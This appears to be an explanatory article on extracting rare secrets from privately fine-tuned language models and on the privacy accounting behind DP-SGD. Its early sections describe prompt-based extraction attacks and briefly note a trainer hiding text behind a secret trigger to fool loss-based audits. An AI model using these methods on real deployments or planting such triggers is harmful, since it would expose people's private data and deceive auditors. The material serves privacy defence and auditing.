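# Subsampling Amplification and the Extraction of Rare Training Examples from Privately Fine-Tuned Models

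## What is extraction of a rare example, and how does private fine-tuning guard against it?

In training-data extraction, someone who can use a language model but has never seen its training data recovers text from that data. This is a particular worry in fine-tuning, where an organization further trains a model that has already learned general language from a very large corpus, using a smaller collection of its own documents, many of them confidential. Differentially private fine-tuning changes the training procedure to put a provable limit on how much any single document can affect the finished model. Whether this usefully limits extraction depends on the details of the training run and on how often the sensitive text occurs.

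Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 100,000 support tickets to draft replies, and one ticket contains a customer's six-digit recovery code. A stranger types the first words of that ticket into the company's chat window, and the model completes the sentence with the code. A blind guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. If the code was random and appeared nowhere else, any success rate well above that comes from the ticket.

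### Extraction in one try and in many

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard laboratory version of this attack, usually called discoverable extraction. An examiner who already has a training example splits it into a prefix and a suffix, prompts the model with the prefix, and checks whether the output matches the suffix word for word. Most researchers run the test with greedy decoding, in which the model outputs its single most probable next token (a word, a fragment of a word or a few digits) at each position. The same prompt then always yields the same text, so a single query gives a yes-or-no result.

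Deployed models often draw each token at random according to its probability instead, and a user can repeat the prompt. Hayes and colleagues show why this matters with an example from Pythia 12B, an open model. The model's top choice matched the true suffix for the first 36 tokens, but the correct 37th token ranked second. Greedy decoding therefore chose a wrong token there and never returned to the true suffix. Random sampling from the 40 most likely tokens reproduced the whole suffix 16.2% of the time.

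Their broader definition counts tries. Let p_z be the chance that one random draw reproduces the suffix exactly. All n independent draws miss with probability (1 − p_z)^n, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p_z)^n.

A record is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if the chance that at least one of n tries reproduces it is at least p. If each try succeeds with probability p_z = 0.162, six tries succeed about 65% of the time and 14 tries about 92%. Suppose the model gives the true code in the ticket a probability of 0.001 and some other code 0.002. Greedy decoding never reveals the true code, but a thousand random draws reveal it with probability 63%. Having to ask repeatedly does little to hinder an attacker who can check candidates elsewhere, such as on a login page.

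Of 10,000 Enron e-mails in the pretraining data of Pythia 2.8B, 1.3% were extractable under the greedy test and up to 9.04% under repeated sampling. Some of these extractions could be luck, because a model will produce almost anything if sampled often enough. To check this, Hayes and colleagues also tested e-mails from a different collection that the model had not seen. Requiring a 90% chance of success within 500,000 queries, they could extract 0.3% of the unseen e-mails and 4.4% of the training e-mails. Most of the extraction therefore reflects memorization, with a small contribution from luck.

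*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) separates targeted extraction, which seeks the suffix of one particular record, from untargeted extraction, which accepts any protected passage. It also separates exact matches from approximate ones. The stranger's attack is targeted and exact, since a code with one wrong digit doesn't work. The paper judges extraction by the absolute probability of the output, not by how much a particular record raised that probability. A model may recite a famous book with high probability even if one copy of the book had little influence on it. For a random code the two measures are nearly the same, because the probability without the ticket is close to zero.

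### Membership and memorization

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already holds a record and tests whether it was in the training data. Extraction shows that a record was in the training data, since the model has reproduced the text, but membership does not imply extraction, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out. Extraction can be much harder than detecting membership. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) compares both risks and reports that one sample would take more than 230,000 attempts to extract with 90% confidence, which corresponds to roughly a one-in-100,000 chance per attempt.

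Memorization usually means something measured by loss, the quantity that training reduces: the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. If the loss on a training record is much lower than on similar unseen text, the record has left a mark. To measure the mark under control, researchers plant canaries, made-up secrets inserted into the training data. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, planted four-digit codes and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the fine-tuned model gave them. From the rank r of the true code they computed its exposure:

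exposure = log2(number of candidates) − log2(r).

A true four-digit code has an exposure of 13.29 bits, the maximum, if it ranks first among all possible codes, and about 1 bit if it ranks in the middle. The maximum for a six-digit code is 19.93 bits. Exposure compares the true code only with other codes, so the true code can rank first even when the model's most likely reply is not a code. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore measure recovery separately.

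These scores are poor predictors of which secrets a model will output. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 e-mail addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four models of roughly one to two billion parameters, then prompted each model with the text that preceded each secret. They measured how well each score separated the secrets the models output from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Loss reached 0.691, exposure 0.689, and a strong membership score 0.544. The same membership score had exceeded 0.96 at distinguishing training records from unseen ones for several models, though those runs used different training settings.

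Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove that loss-based measures of memorization can be wrong about extraction in both directions. They construct one training procedure whose model has memorized a record by every loss-based measure but cannot be made to output it, and another whose model outputs the record in full although every loss-based score looks normal. The second case requires a dishonest trainer who hides the text behind a secret trigger and controls what the model fits, which is a serious problem for regulators who rely on loss-based audits. An honest company with a ticket archive mostly faces the milder first case, in which a worrying score may or may not mean that anyone can extract the code.

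### Why rare text sticks

A model lowers its loss on most text by learning patterns that many records share. A random code follows no pattern, so the model can predict it only by memorizing it. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect with 2,000 synthetic job applications. Most came with a request to extract contact details from the text. A small share came with a request for the applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit figure that did not appear in the application. To measure memorization, they compared each model with one trained on the other half of the data.

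The rarer the favourite-number questions, the more strongly the model memorized the answers. At a 1% share, it memorized them far more than when it trained on those few examples alone. This happened because engineers normally stop training when the loss on held-out data no longer improves, and the easy examples, which were the majority, kept that loss improving for several more passes. Each extra pass showed the model the random numbers again. A company tracking held-out loss while training on its own tickets would see no sign of this memorization.

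Exposure also depends on the layout of the record. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on bank customers' queries, with canary codes in the target answers. When the training query also contained the code, the model learned to copy it, and median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances when measured with the code hidden from the query. When the code was hidden from the query during training, median exposure reached its maximum by 16 appearances.

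This does not mean that a secret seen once will usually be extracted. Noor and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B without privacy protection on 50 secrets that each occurred once, and greedy decoding recovered none of them. But a better prompt or more queries might recover some, and failed attacks cannot rule that out. Differential privacy is attractive because its guarantee holds for every attack, including those nobody has thought of.

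### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy (DP) is a property of a randomized procedure, here the whole training run. Call the run A, and let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, meaning that one is a copy of the other with a single record added or removed. The run is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

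Let S be the set of finished models from which a particular attack extracts the customer's code. The inequality compares the company's training run with a hypothetical one that left out the ticket. At ε = 1, the probability that the company's run produces a model in S is at most 2.7 times the probability for the hypothetical run, plus δ. At ε = 5, the factor is 148. The protection this gives depends on the baseline guess rate, which is the attacker's chance of naming the code without the model.

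The δ term allows for rare failures of the ε limit. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) recommends setting δ far below one divided by the number of records, because in the worst case each record has a separate probability δ of being exposed outright. With 100,000 tickets and δ = 0.000001, the expected number of exposed tickets in that case is 0.1. Common methods that add Gaussian noise do not fail so abruptly.

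The guarantee depends on what counts as one record, called the privacy unit. It can be a single training example, a fixed-length sequence of tokens, or everything that came from one person. Standard implementations protect one row of a batch, so the unit is however many tokens the engineer puts in a row, and Ponomareva and colleagues note that the same ε means something quite different at 32 tokens than at 128. A customer who sent the code in five tickets gets less than the stated protection if the unit is one ticket. Some papers also define neighbouring datasets by swapping one record for another instead of adding or removing one, which makes a guarantee with the same ε about twice as strong. Comparing two systems therefore requires knowing the privacy unit and the definition of neighbours as well as ε.

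### One step of private training

Ordinary fine-tuning repeats a simple operation. It takes a batch of records, computes the gradient (the change to the model's weights that would most quickly reduce the loss on them), and moves the weights a little that way. DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, adds two changes, clipping and noise. One step runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch by including each ticket independently with probability q, the sampling rate.
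2. Compute a separate gradient g for each ticket in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, by dividing g by max(1, ‖g‖/C). A gradient of length 5C shrinks to a fifth of its size, and one shorter than C stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. The factor σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by the expected batch size, multiply by the learning rate, and update the weights.

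In an example run with the 100,000 tickets, q = 0.01, σ = 1 and 1,000 steps, an average batch holds 1,000 tickets, and each ticket takes part in about ten steps. In each of those steps, the ticket with the code can shift the sum by at most C, which is also the standard deviation of the noise in that direction. A pattern that all 1,000 tickets share, such as opening with a greeting, can shift the sum by up to 1,000C, and the noise barely affects a shift that large. This comparison depends on clipping, because without it one unusual ticket could have a gradient of any length. The random draw in step 1 also lowers the computed privacy loss, because an observer cannot tell which steps included the ticket.

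DP-SGD limits learning from rare but useful records as well as from secrets, because it treats both the same way. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that clipping and noise together hinder the learning of unusual examples, and that test error on that part of the data is well above the overall error. In experiments by Noor and colleagues at ε = 5, greedy decoding recovered none of the planted secrets in 9,600 trials across four models, even when a secret occurred 50 times. On a test of logical inference between sentences, Gemma-2-2B answered 86.3% of the questions correctly after training with clipping alone and 73.8% after DP-SGD. VaultGemma-1B dropped from 63.9% to 32.4%, which is about what guessing among the test's three answers would give. The absence of leaks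 from a model that has learned so little is weak evidence that DP stops them. Gemma-2-2B provides stronger evidence because it kept most of its accuracy.

### Who is watching

Someone using a chat interface sees only the finished model's output. Liu and colleagues list some commercial interfaces that return only text and others that also return the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens. Someone who downloads the weights can compute any probability and run queries without a rate limit. The strongest observer sees every intermediate update, as can happen in federated learning, where a server sends partly trained models to users' devices.

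The usual analysis of DP-SGD covers that strongest observer because, as Ponomareva and colleagues explain, it treats the full sequence of noisy gradients as the published output. The weights and the chat answers are computed from that sequence without going back to the tickets, and such processing cannot weaken a DP guarantee. But Che and colleagues caution that a guarantee for the released model alone does not cover an observer of training. Under the usual analysis, the company's ε is calculated for an opponent who saw all 1,000 updates, so it may greatly overstate what the stranger can do.

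The guarantee does not protect against an engineer who can read the tickets, or the gradients before noise is added, because that engineer does not need to attack the model. It also covers only the fine-tuning data. If the customer had once posted the code on a public forum that the original model was trained on, private fine-tuning would not remove it.

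## How does drawing batches at random lower the privacy cost?

In the example run, the ticket with the recovery code is in about ten of the 1,000 batches. If an observer who sees every update also knew which ten, the run's ε would be about 19 at δ = 0.000001. Because the observer does not know, ε is about 2.1. This reduction is called amplification by subsampling, and computing it correctly is most of the difficulty in analysing DP-SGD.

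### One step as a single number

We hold fixed everything about one step except whether the ticket is in the batch, including the current weights and the coin flips for the other 99,999 tickets, and we measure lengths in units of the clipping norm C. If the ticket is not in the batch, the observer sees a fixed vector plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. If it is in the batch, its clipped gradient, of length at most 1, shifts that vector. The noise has the same spread in every direction, so we can rotate the coordinate axes until the shift lies along the first one. The other coordinates, possibly billions of them, then have the same distribution with or without the ticket, so only the first coordinate, z, gives the observer any evidence about whether the ticket was in the batch.

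Mironov, Talwar and Zhang (2019), in *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism*, prove that this simplification is safe. Averaging over the other tickets' coin flips cannot make the two cases easier to tell apart, and neither can a gradient shorter than 1. Writing N(m, σ²) for a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ, the worst case for one step is a choice between two distributions of z:

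- ticket not in the data: N(0, σ²)
- ticket in the data: (1 − q)·N(0, σ²) + q·N(1, σ²)

The second is a mixture. With probability 1 − q the ticket sits out and z looks exactly as it would without it, and with probability q the ticket moves the centre to 1. The evidence in an observed z is the ratio of the two densities,

ratio(z) = 1 − q + q·r(z), where r(z) = exp((2z − 1)/(2σ²)).

Here r(z) is what the ratio would be if the ticket were in every batch. The logarithm of the ratio is the privacy loss. As Steinke (2022) explains in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, its sign indicates which dataset better explains the output, and its size indicates how strong the evidence is.

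In the example run, σ = 1 and q = 0.01. A value of z = 1, typical when the ticket is in the batch, gives a privacy loss of 0.006. Even z = 5, four standard deviations higher, gives only 0.64, compared with 4.5 without sampling. The loss is smaller because the ticket had a 99% chance of being left out of the batch, so the observer has to allow for the possibility that a large z came from noise alone.

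### Why the cost falls with the square of the sampling rate

Rényi divergence measures how far apart two distributions P and Q are. For an order α greater than 1,

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α],

where E_Q is the average over outcomes drawn from Q. Higher orders give more weight to the rare outcomes where the ratio is large. Order 2 shows most simply what sampling does. With P as the mixture and Q as N(0, σ²), the squared ratio is

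(1 + q(r − 1))² = 1 + 2q(r − 1) + q²(r − 1)².

The average of r under N(0, σ²) is exactly 1, because r is one probability density divided by another and the average is over the one in the denominator. The term in q therefore vanishes. The average of r² is exp(1/σ²), which leaves

E[ratio²] = 1 + q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1).

In the example run this is 1.000172, so the order-2 divergence of one step is about 0.000172. Without sampling it would be 1/σ² = 1. Using each ticket one time in a hundred therefore cuts the divergence by a factor of about 5,800, rather than 100. The same cancellation happens at every order, and for moderate orders the divergence of one step is close to (α/2)·q²·(e^(1/σ²) − 1).

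The factor e^(1/σ²) − 1 limits how far sampling can make up for weak noise. It is 0.28 at σ = 2, 1.7 at σ = 1 and 54 at σ = 0.5. Halving the noise from σ = 1 to 0.5 therefore requires cutting the sampling rate q more than fivefold to keep the same order-2 privacy loss. Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues (2024) plotted the noise needed for a fixed ε after 10,000 steps in *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition*. At high sampling rates, the required σ fell roughly in proportion to q. Once σ dropped slightly below 1, reducing q further lowered it very little.

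### A simple formula, and why it adds up badly

There is also an amplification rule for ordinary (ε, δ) guarantees, and it needs only a line of algebra. Take any set of outcomes, and let P₀ be its probability without the ticket and P₁ its probability when the ticket is certainly in the batch. If the step without sampling is (ε, δ)-private, then P₁ ≤ e^ε·P₀ + δ. With sampling, the probability becomes

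(1 − q)P₀ + qP₁ ≤ (1 + q(e^ε − 1))·P₀ + qδ.

The sampled step is therefore (ε′, δ′)-private with

ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = qδ.

The same bound holds for the comparison in the other direction. At q = 0.01, sampling lowers a step's ε from 1 to 0.017, a reduction of about 59-fold. It lowers an ε of 5 only to 0.91, because the sampling rate multiplies e^ε − 1 rather than ε.

Basic composition bounds the privacy loss of many steps by adding their ε values and adding their δ values. To keep the total δ of the example run at 10⁻⁶, each of the 1,000 steps can have a δ of 10⁻⁹ after sampling, which corresponds to 10⁻⁷ before sampling. One unsampled Gaussian step with σ = 1 and a δ of 10⁻⁷ has an ε of about 5.35. Amplification lowers this to 1.13, but over 1,000 steps the total ε is still about 1,130, which is too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

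The training run is not that leaky. Basic composition assumes the worst outcome at every step, and Steinke shows how unlikely that is with k released counts, each protected by Laplace noise (a noise distribution with a sharp peak). For the total loss to reach the sum of the ε values in that example, all k noise draws must be positive, which has probability 2^(−k). A stronger composition theorem allows for this by accepting a small extra failure probability δ″. For k steps that are each (ε, δ)-private, it gives a total of

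ε·√(2k·ln(1/δ″)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

When ε is small, the first term dominates and the bound on total privacy loss grows with the square root of the number of steps. When ε is 1.13, the second term alone exceeds 2,000, so the stronger theorem gives a worse bound than simple addition.

Both calculations reduce each step to one (ε, δ) pair before adding the steps together, which discards the fact that nearly every step has a loss close to zero. Today's privacy accountants keep more of the distribution of losses until the end.

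### The moments and Rényi accountants

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first of these, the moments accountant. It tracks averages of e^(λL), where L is the privacy loss and λ is a positive number. The logarithms of these averages add from step to step, even when each step depends on the results of earlier ones, as in training. Markov's inequality, which bounds how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, then turns the total into an (ε, δ) guarantee. With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, the moments accountant gave ε = 1.26 after 10,000 steps and 2.55 after 40,000, compared with 9.34 and 24.22 from the stronger composition theorem.

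Later work expresses the same bookkeeping as Rényi divergence, with α = λ + 1. The procedure has three parts: compute D_α for one step, multiply by T, and convert with

ε = T·D_α + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

This holds for every order, so the accountant tries many and keeps the smallest result. Mironov and colleagues prove a neat closed form for one step, 2αq²/σ², but it requires σ of at least 4 and so does not cover the example run. For whole-number orders they also give an exact sum:

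E[ratio^α] = Σ over k from 0 to α of C(α, k)·(1 − q)^(α−k)·q^k·exp(k(k − 1)/(2σ²)),

where C(α, k) is the number of ways of choosing k items from α. For the example run it gives the following.

| Order α | Rényi cost of 1,000 steps | Resulting ε at δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 13.99 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 4.97 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 3.35 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 2.87 |
| 9 | 1.78 | 3.51 |

Low orders have small moments but convert to a loose ε, because they only weakly constrain rare large losses. Higher orders convert better, but the last term of the sum, q^α·exp(α(α − 1)/(2σ²)), eventually grows too quickly. That term makes up about 2% of the sum's excess over 1 at order 8 and 30% at order 9. The best whole-number order gives ε = 2.87. Many current programs use a sharper final conversion, which gives about 2.4 from the same moments. Both are valid upper bounds, but neither is tight.

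### Adding up the whole distribution of losses

A tighter method keeps the full distribution of the privacy loss. The total loss of a run is the sum of the losses of its steps, so its distribution is the one-step distribution convolved with itself T times. Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, describe a fast way to compute this:

1. Take the exact distribution of the one-step loss, cut off its extreme ends and round the rest to a grid.
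2. Shift the grid slightly so that the rounded distribution has the same mean as the original.
3. Apply a fast Fourier transform, which turns repeated convolution into raising numbers to the power T, and transform back.
4. Read off δ for any ε from the distribution of the total loss Y, using δ(ε) = E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε−Y))].

The second step, matching the means, makes the method practical because the rounding errors from different training steps then tend to cancel. The total error grows with √T instead of T, so a much coarser grid is enough. The program returns upper and lower bounds on the true curve, and the upper bound provides the privacy guarantee. Gopi and colleagues restrict their program to δ above 10⁻¹⁰ because ordinary computer arithmetic becomes unreliable below that.

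For the example run, adding up the whole loss distribution gives an ε of about 2.1, compared with 2.87 from the moments. The difference comes entirely from the analysis, since the noise, the data and the finished model are the same. An engineer with a fixed target for ε can therefore add less noise by switching to the tighter accountant.

### The Gaussian approximation

A sum of many small independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, and privacy losses are no exception. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, built a form of differential privacy around this fact. They start from a test. An observer looks at the output and decides whether the ticket was in the data, and can err by seeing a ticket that was absent (a false positive) or missing one that was present (a false negative). The trade-off function f gives the lowest false-negative rate that any test can reach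 at each false-positive rate. A run is μ-Gaussian private if telling the two datasets apart is at least as hard as telling N(0, 1) from N(μ, 1) on the basis of one draw. Its trade-off function is then at least

G_μ(x) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − x) − μ),

where x is the false-positive rate and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.

Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, applied this to DP-SGD with independent draws. As the number of steps grows while q√T stays roughly constant, the whole run approaches μ-Gaussian privacy with

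μ = q·√(T·(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

The formula follows from the order-2 calculation above. The variance of the loss in one step is about q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1), the variance over T steps is T times that, and μ is the square root of the total. For the example run, μ = 0.01 × √(1,000 × 1.718), or about 0.41. An observer who accepts a 5% false alarm rate would then detect the ticket's presence about 11% of the time.

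Doubling the sampling rate q doubles μ, and so does quadrupling the number of steps T. If the number of passes over the data, qT, stays fixed, μ grows with √q, so smaller batches give stronger privacy at the same σ. They also make the model harder to train, because the same amount of noise is added to the sum of fewer gradients.

### The error in the far tail

The Gaussian approximation is good in the middle of the loss distribution and poor in the tail. For the example run, it gives an ε of about 1.84 at δ = 10⁻⁶, lower than the 2.1 from the full loss distribution. At ε = 2.1, it gives a δ roughly thirty times too small. Gopi and colleagues also found that, at q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷, the Gaussian approximation could considerably understate ε, while the moments accountant considerably overstated it.

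The cause is that the loss of a single step is lopsided. When the ticket is in the data, the loss can never fall below ln(1 − q), which is −0.01 in the example run, but it has no upper limit. In most steps the ticket is not in the batch, and the loss is slightly negative or close to zero. Occasionally the ticket is in the batch and the noise points the same way as its gradient, which gives a large positive loss. Over a thousand steps, the middle of the total loss's distribution comes close to a bell curve, but the right tail does not, because it depends on a few of these large losses. Over the whole example run, the chance that some single step has a loss above 4 is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, yet the Gaussian approximation puts the chance that all 1,000 steps together exceed 4 at about 2 × 10⁻²¹.

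Dong and colleagues prove a Berry–Esseen bound on the error of their approximation. Such bounds allow an additive error that shrinks roughly as 1/√T. An error of 0.01 hardly matters to an observer with a 5% false-positive rate, but it is 10,000 times larger than a δ of 0.000001.

Tests for rare secrets fall in this far tail. The observer's test that corresponds to a lucky blind guess at the six-digit code has a false-positive rate of one in a million, which is about 4.75 standard deviations from the centre of the Gaussian curve. An approximation that works well for a typical membership test can therefore understate the risk to the recovery code.

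Bu and colleagues describe the approximation as very accurate in their own experiments on images, reviews and film ratings. On one image-classification run with σ = 1.3, it gave ε = 0.83, while the moments accountant gave 1.19. They attribute the gap to looseness in the moments accountant, which probably explains much of it, especially with that much noise. But the results of Gopi and colleagues show that some of such a gap can be error in the Gaussian figure, and comparing the two methods alone cannot separate the causes. The formula for μ is useful for choosing settings, but a stated guarantee should come from a numerical accountant with proven error bounds.

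### What the theorem assumes

All of these calculations start from the same pair of distributions, N(0, σ²) and the mixture. If the training program does not match that pair, a more precise accountant still computes the privacy loss of a different procedure.

The first requirement is that each example be drawn independently of the other examples and of earlier steps. Abadi and colleagues assumed this to simplify the analysis, but noted that in practice programs shuffle the examples and split them into groups for efficiency.

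Batch membership must also stay secret. Bu and colleagues stress that the sampled batch is an intermediate result that the algorithm does not release. If a training log listing ticket numbers by batch leaks, or someone publishes the random seed that produced the draws, an observer could learn which ten steps used the ticket. For that observer, the training amounts to ten ordinary Gaussian steps, equivalent to a single one with μ = √10/σ, or 3.16, which gives the ε of about 19 at the start of this section. The guarantee therefore depends on keeping the company's log files secret, even though they contain no ticket text.

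The accountant has to use the same definition of neighbouring datasets as the stated guarantee. The mixture above describes adding or removing one ticket, which moves the sum by at most C. Replacing one ticket with another can move it by 2C, since the old and new gradients may point in opposite directions. Among the founding papers, Mironov and colleagues add or remove a record, while Dong and colleagues replace one. Dong and colleagues also analyse batches of a fixed size, so their formula for μ differs from the one Bu and colleagues derived for independent draws.

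Finally, each privacy unit must contribute at most one clipped gradient to a step. If the program splits a long ticket into four rows and clips each separately, the ticket can move the sum by up to 4C when all four rows enter the same batch. It also has four chances to enter each batch. The same problem arises with the customer who sent the code in five tickets.

### Known accounting errors

Lebeda and colleagues wrote a paper about some common mismatches of this kind. The most serious is using an accountant that assumes a different sampling method from the one used in training. For 10,000 steps with q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 0.000001, they computed ε = 0.96 for independent draws and 15.26 for random batches of a fixed size. The accountant they used from Opacus, a software library for private training, assumes independent draws, so an engineer who used it with fixed-size batches would report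 ε = 0.96 when the true value is 15.26.

A subtler error is to account only for removing the sensitive record and not for adding it. Removal is generally the worse case for one sampled step at every ε of zero or more, but adding can be worse once steps are composed. Lebeda and colleagues show this with a small example. A procedure outputs one bit, which is 0 with probability 3/4 if the sensitive record is not in the batch and 1 with probability 3/4 if it is. The record enters the batch half the time. After two rounds, the δ needed at e^ε = 4/3 is 11/48 for adding the record and 8/48 for removing it. At e^ε = 2, removal is the worse case, with a δ of 1/8 compared with 1/16 for adding.

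The fix is to compute δ over the whole run for both adding and removing an example, then take the larger value at each ε. Google's privacy library already does this. Lebeda and colleagues searched a wide range of settings for the subsampled Gaussian mechanism and found no case where adding was worse, and they conjecture that there is none. Checking only removal may therefore be harmless for DP-SGD, but checking both directions takes little extra computation and avoids relying on a conjecture.

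Replacing one record with another is harder to analyze because a record's gradient changes from step to step. The old record might stand out in the first step and the new one in the second, and accounting for k steps requires checking k + 1 such combinations. For fixed-size batches, Lebeda and colleagues had no proof that these combinations include the worst case. They also found that an earlier paper was mistaken in claiming that independent draws and fixed-size batches give identical privacy under replacement.

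Engineers usually calculate q by dividing their chosen batch size by the size of the dataset. That size is itself private under the add-or-remove definition, so using it can leak a little information. Lebeda and colleagues consider this a small detail for independent draws and suggest using a noisy estimate of the size.

They also recommend publishing the accounting settings and recalculating older results before comparing systems. In the example run, the same training gives ε = 2.87 with the original moments conversion and about 2.1 with the full loss distribution. If a new method has a published ε of 2.1 and an older one has 2.87, the difference may come entirely from the accounting.

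## How does a privacy guarantee become a cap on extraction?

The example run has an ε of about 2.1, but the customer whose recovery code is in the ticket cares about the chance that a stranger obtains the code. A short proof combines ε with the baseline guess rate to give an upper bound on the chance of extraction by any attack. For a random six-digit code in the example run, the bound is about seven in a million.

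### Reconstruction robustness

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) supplies the standard definition. The attacker knows every training record except one, knows the training algorithm and its settings, and sees what training released. About the missing record z, the attacker knows only a probability distribution π, the prior, which describes how likely each possible value is. The attacker then makes a guess, and an error function ℓ measures how far the guess is from z. A training procedure M is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if, for every set D₋ of other records and every attack R,

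P[ℓ(z, R(M(D₋ ∪ {z}))) ≤ η] ≤ γ.

The probability covers both the draw of z from the prior and the randomness of training. For the recovery code, the error is 0 if all six digits match and 1 otherwise, so any η below 1 requires an exact match. Other harms need different error functions. Balle and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car, where revealing the licence plate may be enough to breach privacy completely, even if the attacker gets the background wrong.

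A value of γ means little until one knows how easy the secret was to guess. The baseline guess rate is

κ = the largest value, over all fixed guesses g, of P[ℓ(z, g) ≤ η].

κ is the success rate of the best attacker who ignores the model. For a uniformly random six-digit code and a single guess, κ is one in a million. If the attacker may submit m guesses, κ is the total probability of the m most likely values, which is m in a million for the same code.

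The prior must account for everything the attacker knows apart from the model. Che and colleagues condition it on the text before the secret and on all the other training records. If the first two digits of every recovery code are a branch number printed on the customer's receipt, κ is one in 10,000 for someone holding the receipt. If a second ticket repeats the code, an attacker who knows the other tickets has κ = 1, and the bound is useless.

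### The proof

The argument treats an extraction attack as a test for whether the ticket was in the data.

1. Fix one possible code z. Let s_z be the chance that the attack names z when the ticket containing z is in the data. Let a_z be the chance that the same attack names z when the company trains on the other 99,999 tickets alone.
2. Turn the attack into a membership test that answers "present" whenever the attack names z. Its false-positive rate is a_z and its false-negative rate is 1 − s_z. No test can have a false-negative rate below the trade-off function f, so 1 − s_z ≥ f(a_z), which rearranges to s_z ≤ 1 − f(a_z).
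3. Average over codes drawn from the prior. The curve 1 − f is concave, meaning that it bends downwards, so the average of 1 − f(a_z) is at most 1 − f evaluated at the average a_z. This is Jensen's inequality.
4. Bound that average. Without the ticket, the output of training contains no information about z, so whatever the attack names is a blind guess and is right with probability at most κ. Since 1 − f never decreases, the attack's average success is at most 1 − f(κ).

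An attack that ignores the model and always answers 123456 has a_z equal to 1 for the code 123456 and 0 for every other code. The average is one in a million, as step 4 requires.

The extraction cap is 1 − f(κ). The proof holds however the attack chooses its prompts, however many it sends and however it decodes the replies. Che and colleagues therefore apply the cap to attackers who query a language model adaptively without limit and then submit a list of m candidates. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) proves the same inequality for any attack whose success can be scored between 0 and 1, including attempts to infer one attribute of a person.

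The cap takes a simple form for each common guarantee:

- For ε-DP with δ = 0, it is the smaller of e^ε·κ and 1 − e^(−ε)·(1 − κ).
- For (ε, δ)-DP, it is at most δ + e^ε·κ.
- For μ-Gaussian privacy, it is Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + μ).

In the Gaussian form, Φ⁻¹(κ) converts κ, the success probability of a blind guess, to a position on the standard normal curve, and training can raise that position by at most μ standard deviations. A blind guess at a six-digit code is 4.75 standard deviations below the mean, so the chance of success stays small when μ is small.

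Balle and colleagues proved the e^ε·κ bound, along with a version for Rényi divergence, (κ·e^D)^((α−1)/α), where D is the divergence of order α. They also proved a converse, in which one of two possible records has prior probability 1/(e^ε + 1) and the other has the rest (27% and 73% at ε = 1). If, for every such pair of records, no attack succeeds more often than always guessing the likelier one, the procedure is ε-DP with δ = 0. Stopping an attacker who has already narrowed the secret to two options therefore requires full differential privacy. An attacker who faces a million options needs much more information from the model, so an ε too large to hide membership can still protect the code.

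The cap depends heavily on the conversion method. Kulynych and colleagues calculated how much the state-level release of the 2020 US Census (ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰) could raise an attacker's chance of inferring an attribute, at the worst possible baseline. The cap on this gain is more than 99 percentage points under a standard formula based on ε, 73 under a Rényi calculation, and 52 under the trade-off function.

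### A cap computed directly from the training settings

For DP-SGD there is no need to pass through ε at all. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, start from the same comparison as the accountants, extended to all T steps. Let Q be the distribution of T independent draws from N(0, σ²). Let P be the distribution that results from flipping a coin with probability q at each step and adding 1 to that step's draw when the coin comes up heads. Q describes what an observer of every update sees when the ticket is absent, and P describes the worst case when it is present. The blow-up function is

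B_κ(P, Q) = the largest P-probability of any event whose Q-probability is at most κ.

No reconstruction attack on T steps of DP-SGD succeeds with probability above B_κ(P, Q). This is again 1 − f(κ), with f now the exact trade-off function of the training settings. The best event collects the outcomes where P is largest relative to Q, which suggests a way to estimate the cap by simulation:

1. Draw N samples from Q, each a list of T numbers w₁, …, w_T.
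2. For each sample, compute the ratio P/Q, which is the product over the T steps of 1 − q + q·exp((2w_t − 1)/(2σ²)).
3. Sort the ratios, add up the κN largest and divide by N.

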